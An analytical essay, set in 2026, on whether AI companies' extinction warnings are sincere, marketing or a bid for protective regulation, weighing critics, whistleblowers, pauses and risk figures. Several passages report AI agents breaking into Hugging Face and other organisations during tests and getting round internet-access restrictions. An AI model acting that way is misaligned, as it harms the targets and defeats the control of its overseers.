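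Seymour applies this argument to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can use software tools to carry out tasks, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his essay, he says that OpenAI had given the agents tools and loosened their restrictions, so they did what it had prepared them to do rather than rebelling. He may be right that they had no wish to rebel, but OpenAI had not meant them to attack Hugging Face, and a break-in is just as dangerous to a company whether or not the agents responsible have desires.

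### Three versions of the charge

Andrew Ng gave three reasons why a company might exaggerate the danger of its own product. According to NDTV Profit, he told the New Delhi conference in October that such warnings were "great PR", that they persuaded investors the technology must be powerful, and that they encouraged governments to restrict free models. He called those models "a huge competitive threat" to companies that had spent billions on their own. He also thought companies had an incentive to blame their software for accidents by saying "my rogue AI did it".

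Other critics usually stress one or two of these reasons. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the advertising argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), joking that a technology that can end civilisation should have no trouble with your work emails. Seymour argues that a technology able to destroy humanity also looks worth an enormous share of society's money. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx claims in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents generate press coverage and impress potential investors.

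Steve Eisman, an investor known for profiting from the 2008 financial crisis, told the business channel CNBC that AI companies were nervous because they had no "moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors out. He said they were trying to "manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", Asianet Newsable reports.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. Eisman thinks the companies are weak and know it, while Seymour and Marx think the warnings make them look powerful. A company could tell investors that it is unbeatable and ask governments to protect it from competitors, but each audience might hear what it told the other. A critic who switches between the two arguments can also explain any outcome, by saying that the warning impressed investors if the company's value rises, and that the company wanted regulation if it falls.

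### The warnings of 2019, 2023 and 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable prose, and held back the full version because it feared people would misuse it. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model that November. In her Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson writes that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

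OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so it can't have withheld the full version of GPT-2 to win customers straight away. It did need investors, though. It set up a profit-making arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The timing is consistent with both a bid for investment and a sincere precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. If GPT-2 did little harm, OpenAI probably overestimated the danger, but that doesn't show it was pretending to be worried.

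In March 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak called for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of other people in signing a one-sentence statement. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics at the time also described such warnings as marketing. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* called them "AI Panic Marketing" and gave Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as its first example.

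In April 2026, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and publicised the decision with a slick video. Olson suspected a marketing strategy but admitted she couldn't judge the warning without knowing more about the model. Outside tests later supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable.

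Olson also wrote in April that company heads were talking less about existential risk and now preferred to warn about jobs and cyber attacks. Five months later, talk of existential risk returned because an Anthropic employee, Coxon, had resigned. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei then called on the industry to slow down. A company might plan a campaign like the one for Mythos, but it is harder to believe that Anthropic planned for an employee to accuse it of irresponsibility two months before it sold shares to the public.

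### Do customers want a dangerous product?

A warning can attract attention. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But a product can be famous and still sell badly, so the charge that warnings are advertising depends on what customers learn from them.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was useful to banks because a model that finds flaws in operating systems can help a bank find its own flaws before criminals do. The same skill makes the model both dangerous and worth buying. Hubinger, by contrast, warned that developers don't know how to keep more advanced versions under control, which is a defect in a product a bank might connect to its accounts. Serazio's joke about emails doesn't account for this difference. A system could be capable of terrible damage and still be a poor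 choice for handling somebody's correspondence, especially if it might send emails without being asked.

The companies' paid advertisements suggest that they see the difference too. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI from recent years and found themes such as efficiency and helping people run businesses. The commercials suggest using AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If a company thought warnings of extinction would sell subscriptions, it could put them in its commercials. This evidence isn't decisive, because a company might leave the warnings to journalists, who repeat them for free. But it does suggest that companies want AI to seem ordinary when they write their own sales pitches.

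Olson cites psychology studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their own argument, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. By this reasoning, Altman gains trust when he tells the US Senate that AI could "go quite wrong". The effect is plausible for a modest admission, such as a carmaker conceding that its car is small, but those studies can't show whether it also works when a company admits that its product may kill its customers.

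### Do investors pay for fear?

The warnings haven't scared investors away. J. P. Meyboom, in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, points out that companies such as Anthropic warn about AI and then raise tens of billions of dollars. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing a share offering that analysts thought might value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing before the companies' stock market debuts. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* goes further. It claims that the industry regularly tells people AI could kill them because the warning "excites investors".

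A funding round that follows a warning about AI doesn't show that the warning attracted investors. If a company warns about AI every month and raises money twice a year, every funding round will come within a month of a warning, even if no investor has read one. Investors also had other reasons to buy shares, such as rapidly growing revenue.

No published study seems to have tested whether warnings of danger raise investment in AI companies, their valuations or their sales. Both critics who say that fear sells AI and defenders who deny it are therefore guessing.

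Researchers could test the claim by comparing share prices. If an AI company's shares rise 3% on the day after a warning, while those of similar companies rise 1%, the warning may have added two percentage points. They would need to repeat this for many warnings, since other news could move the price on any one day. Anthropic had no listed shares until November 2026, so nobody could have done this for its earlier warnings. Even with a share price, the Mythos announcement would be hard to interpret, because it described both the danger and the evidence of the model's ability, and investors may have responded only to the ability.

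An experiment would test whether warnings that AI is dangerous help sell it. Researchers could show 500 purchasing managers a description of a model with its test results, and show another 500 the same description with a warning that the model might escape human control. If the second group offered to pay more, that would be the first direct evidence that the warnings work as advertising. A similar experiment with fund managers would test whether the warnings attract investors.

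Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks the warnings have the opposite effect of good marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and after Coxon's resignation politicians called for hearings and pauses. The companies need to grow fast to justify their valuations, so pauses in building data centres would cost them a great deal. If this was marketing, he concluded, it was "a massive failure". He also expected the controversy to hurt both companies' plans to go public.

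Anthropic's share sale in November makes that last prediction look doubtful, although the shares might have sold for more without the controversy. Kantrowitz's argument is also stronger against a deliberate campaign by the companies than against a warning from one employee, who doesn't have to weigh the cost of a delayed data centre. Kantrowitz himself points out that speaking out can make a whistleblower's career even while it harms the company. But Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he supported Coxon, so a political backlash could have hurt him too.

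### Do the companies want rules that stop their rivals?

Regulation can protect big companies, because many of the costs of obeying a rule don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on complying, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A university group that gives its model away might have to stop. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

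The companies have asked for rules. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post. But the companies' lobbying doesn't consistently follow the plan Eisman describes. Citing documents obtained from the European Commission, Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

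A company that wanted regulation to crush small rivals would be unlikely to have opposed that bill for being too strict, though a company that wanted to write the rules itself might have. A law with a threshold as high as $100 million mostly burdens the largest companies, including any that support it, whereas requiring a licence for every model would burden newcomers far more. To show that a company is using fear to shut out competitors, a critic needs to examine how the rule the company wants would affect those competitors.

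The industry's leaders also disagree. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, called the extinction warnings "cheap" and "made up". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe systems. Both men would lose money from a slowdown, so their opposition to a slowdown is no better evidence about the danger than Amodei's support for one. But the disagreement does make an industry-wide plot less likely.

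If the warnings were meant to produce federal regulation, they had not succeeded by the end of September. President Trump called the fears a "hoax", and the safety accord he and six technology companies signed on 29 September was voluntary. This is weak evidence about motive, since companies could have been seeking regulation even though they failed to get it. But it does show that a company can't count on fear to produce the rules it wants.

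Seymour has a nearly opposite complaint about regulation. He thinks unfounded threats divert opposition and lawmakers from present harms, such as employers using the prospect of automation to hold down wages, and data centres consuming huge amounts of water and energy. Attention is limited, so he may be right. But campaigns against future dangers and present harms can also help each other. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the backlash had mostly concerned jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres until Coxon resigned. Kantrowitz expected Coxon's warning to help people who wanted to stop data centres, which are among the harms Seymour fears will be neglected.

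### Warnings from people with little to sell

Fear of AI is much older than ChatGPT. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that intelligent machines might exterminate humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Around that time, the journalist Mark O'Connell spent months listening to people in San Francisco, London and Oxford who held such views. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls that AI was then still mostly an abstract idea. His account is useful evidence that people held these views before there was a chatbot to sell. He didn't believe them, and he has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic, which he says owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors.

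Altman's 2015 email about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI also predates OpenAI. Seymour himself doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, and notes that people in technology have made such claims for years. This history shows that nobody invented the fear to sell today's products. But someone who sincerely worried about AI in 2014 and runs an AI company in 2026 may repeat the warning partly because it now attracts money, perhaps without realizing it.

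Several researchers have left their companies over safety. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI to its intended aims, left in 2024 because he thought safety had come second to "shiny products". Doyle recounts that Mrinank Sharma, who had run a safety team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, saying that the world was in peril and that he would study poetry. He is unlikely to have chosen poetry for the money. Leike's complaint, however, was about OpenAI's priorities, and someone could share it without expecting AI to cause extinction.

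Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left the company. Employees have to stay for six months before they receive shares, and he left after four, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) and later reports. He therefore gained nothing from a rise in Anthropic's value. But he still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have gained value if his warning made AI look more powerful and would probably have lost value if it led to a slowdown.

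Coxon also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He was worried that pressure to move fast would lead companies to cut corners. This admission makes him more believable, because a whistleblower who only wanted attention would have had good reason to leave it out. But it also means that he was predicting misconduct at Anthropic rather than reporting it.

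Coxon also answered the marketing charge in his post, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Henry Blodget did the reverse when he praised shares in public and mocked them in private. If Coxon is right, the public warnings understate what the executives believe. But he is one person describing private conversations, and a sceptic could reply that people who work together for years on a frightening project may frighten each other.

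Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that technology companies have long promoted a myth of brilliant men creating things that nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. On this view, the warnings are sincere but still flatter the people who give them, because claiming to have made something that could end the world is also claiming to be very important.

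### Pauses and a cancelled release

Pausing its own work is stronger evidence of what a company believes than issuing a statement. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Axios reported. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier forms of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped more of the work in which its most capable models used tools, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access.

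OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic had publicised its restrictions on Mythos with a video, but the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper's report of failed tests, which looks much less like a publicity campaign. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI sales while it was trying to raise money at a higher valuation.

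These decisions show that the companies took seriously the risk that their agents would break into other people's computers. They are weaker evidence that anyone there expects human extinction. A company that considered extinction absurd would still have reason to stop training agents that attack other businesses, because the victims might sue and regulators might investigate. Ng sees the same events as engineering problems that companies can find and fix, as aircraft makers do. Pausing to fix a fault fits his view at least as well as it fits Coxon's.

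Serazio accepts that the warnings may be sincere. He writes that Coxon's fears and the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering "are not mutually exclusive", and that the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it. He is right that the two can go together, just as a fire officer who truly fears fires may also sell more smoke alarms by warning people about fires. But if intention doesn't matter, the charge is only that warnings increase sales or investment, not that anyone is dishonest. Nobody has measured whether they do. Serazio's version is fairer to Coxon than most, but it doesn't give listeners a reason to think that Coxon exaggerated.

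### Ten per cent within a decade

People can sincerely believe a figure that has little support. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and writes that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was well placed to describe what his colleagues thought. But he writes that whether their fears are justified is partly speculation and partly outside Coxon's expertise.

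A sincere warning can still be wrong, as some earlier ones were. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was only months from AI that would improve itself out of control. Doyle mentions Guy McPherson, an ecologist who predicted that climate change would leave no humans on Earth by 2026.

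The figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10% within ten years. Coxon put it at about 10%, apparently by the end of the decade, which was little more than four years away. Hinton has said 10% to 20% within thirty years. If the risk were the same every year, Coxon's figure would imply about 22% over ten years and Hinton's between 3% and 7%. Yet Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". He may have become more worried, or he may expect most of the risk to come early in the thirty years. Or perhaps none of the three means the figure very precisely.

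Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* suggests the last explanation. It argues that AI researchers are assigning probabilities to something they have no framework for estimating, and that most know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. Kantrowitz calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and complains that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics.

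The figure depends partly on knowledge from outside AI research, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives within ten years, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if they do. Multiplying these gives 10%. Her work may help her judge the first step and perhaps the second. But the third depends on things like biology, weapons and how well scattered people can survive a catastrophe. If she changed the 40% to 4%, the total would fall to 1%, and she couldn't tell from anything she had seen at an AI company which figure was better. Hubinger's post gave only a total, so readers can't tell which step worried him most.

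People with no shares in AI companies have given much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group has much authority, though, because both badly underestimated AI's progress on tests.

A risk that can't be quantified may still be large, and Kantrowitz himself thinks it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely. A government deciding whether to require outside inspections of AI companies doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1% or 10%, because inspections would be a small burden compared with even a 1% chance of everyone dying. It would need a better estimate before stopping all development, since that could delay new medicines and other benefits for many years.
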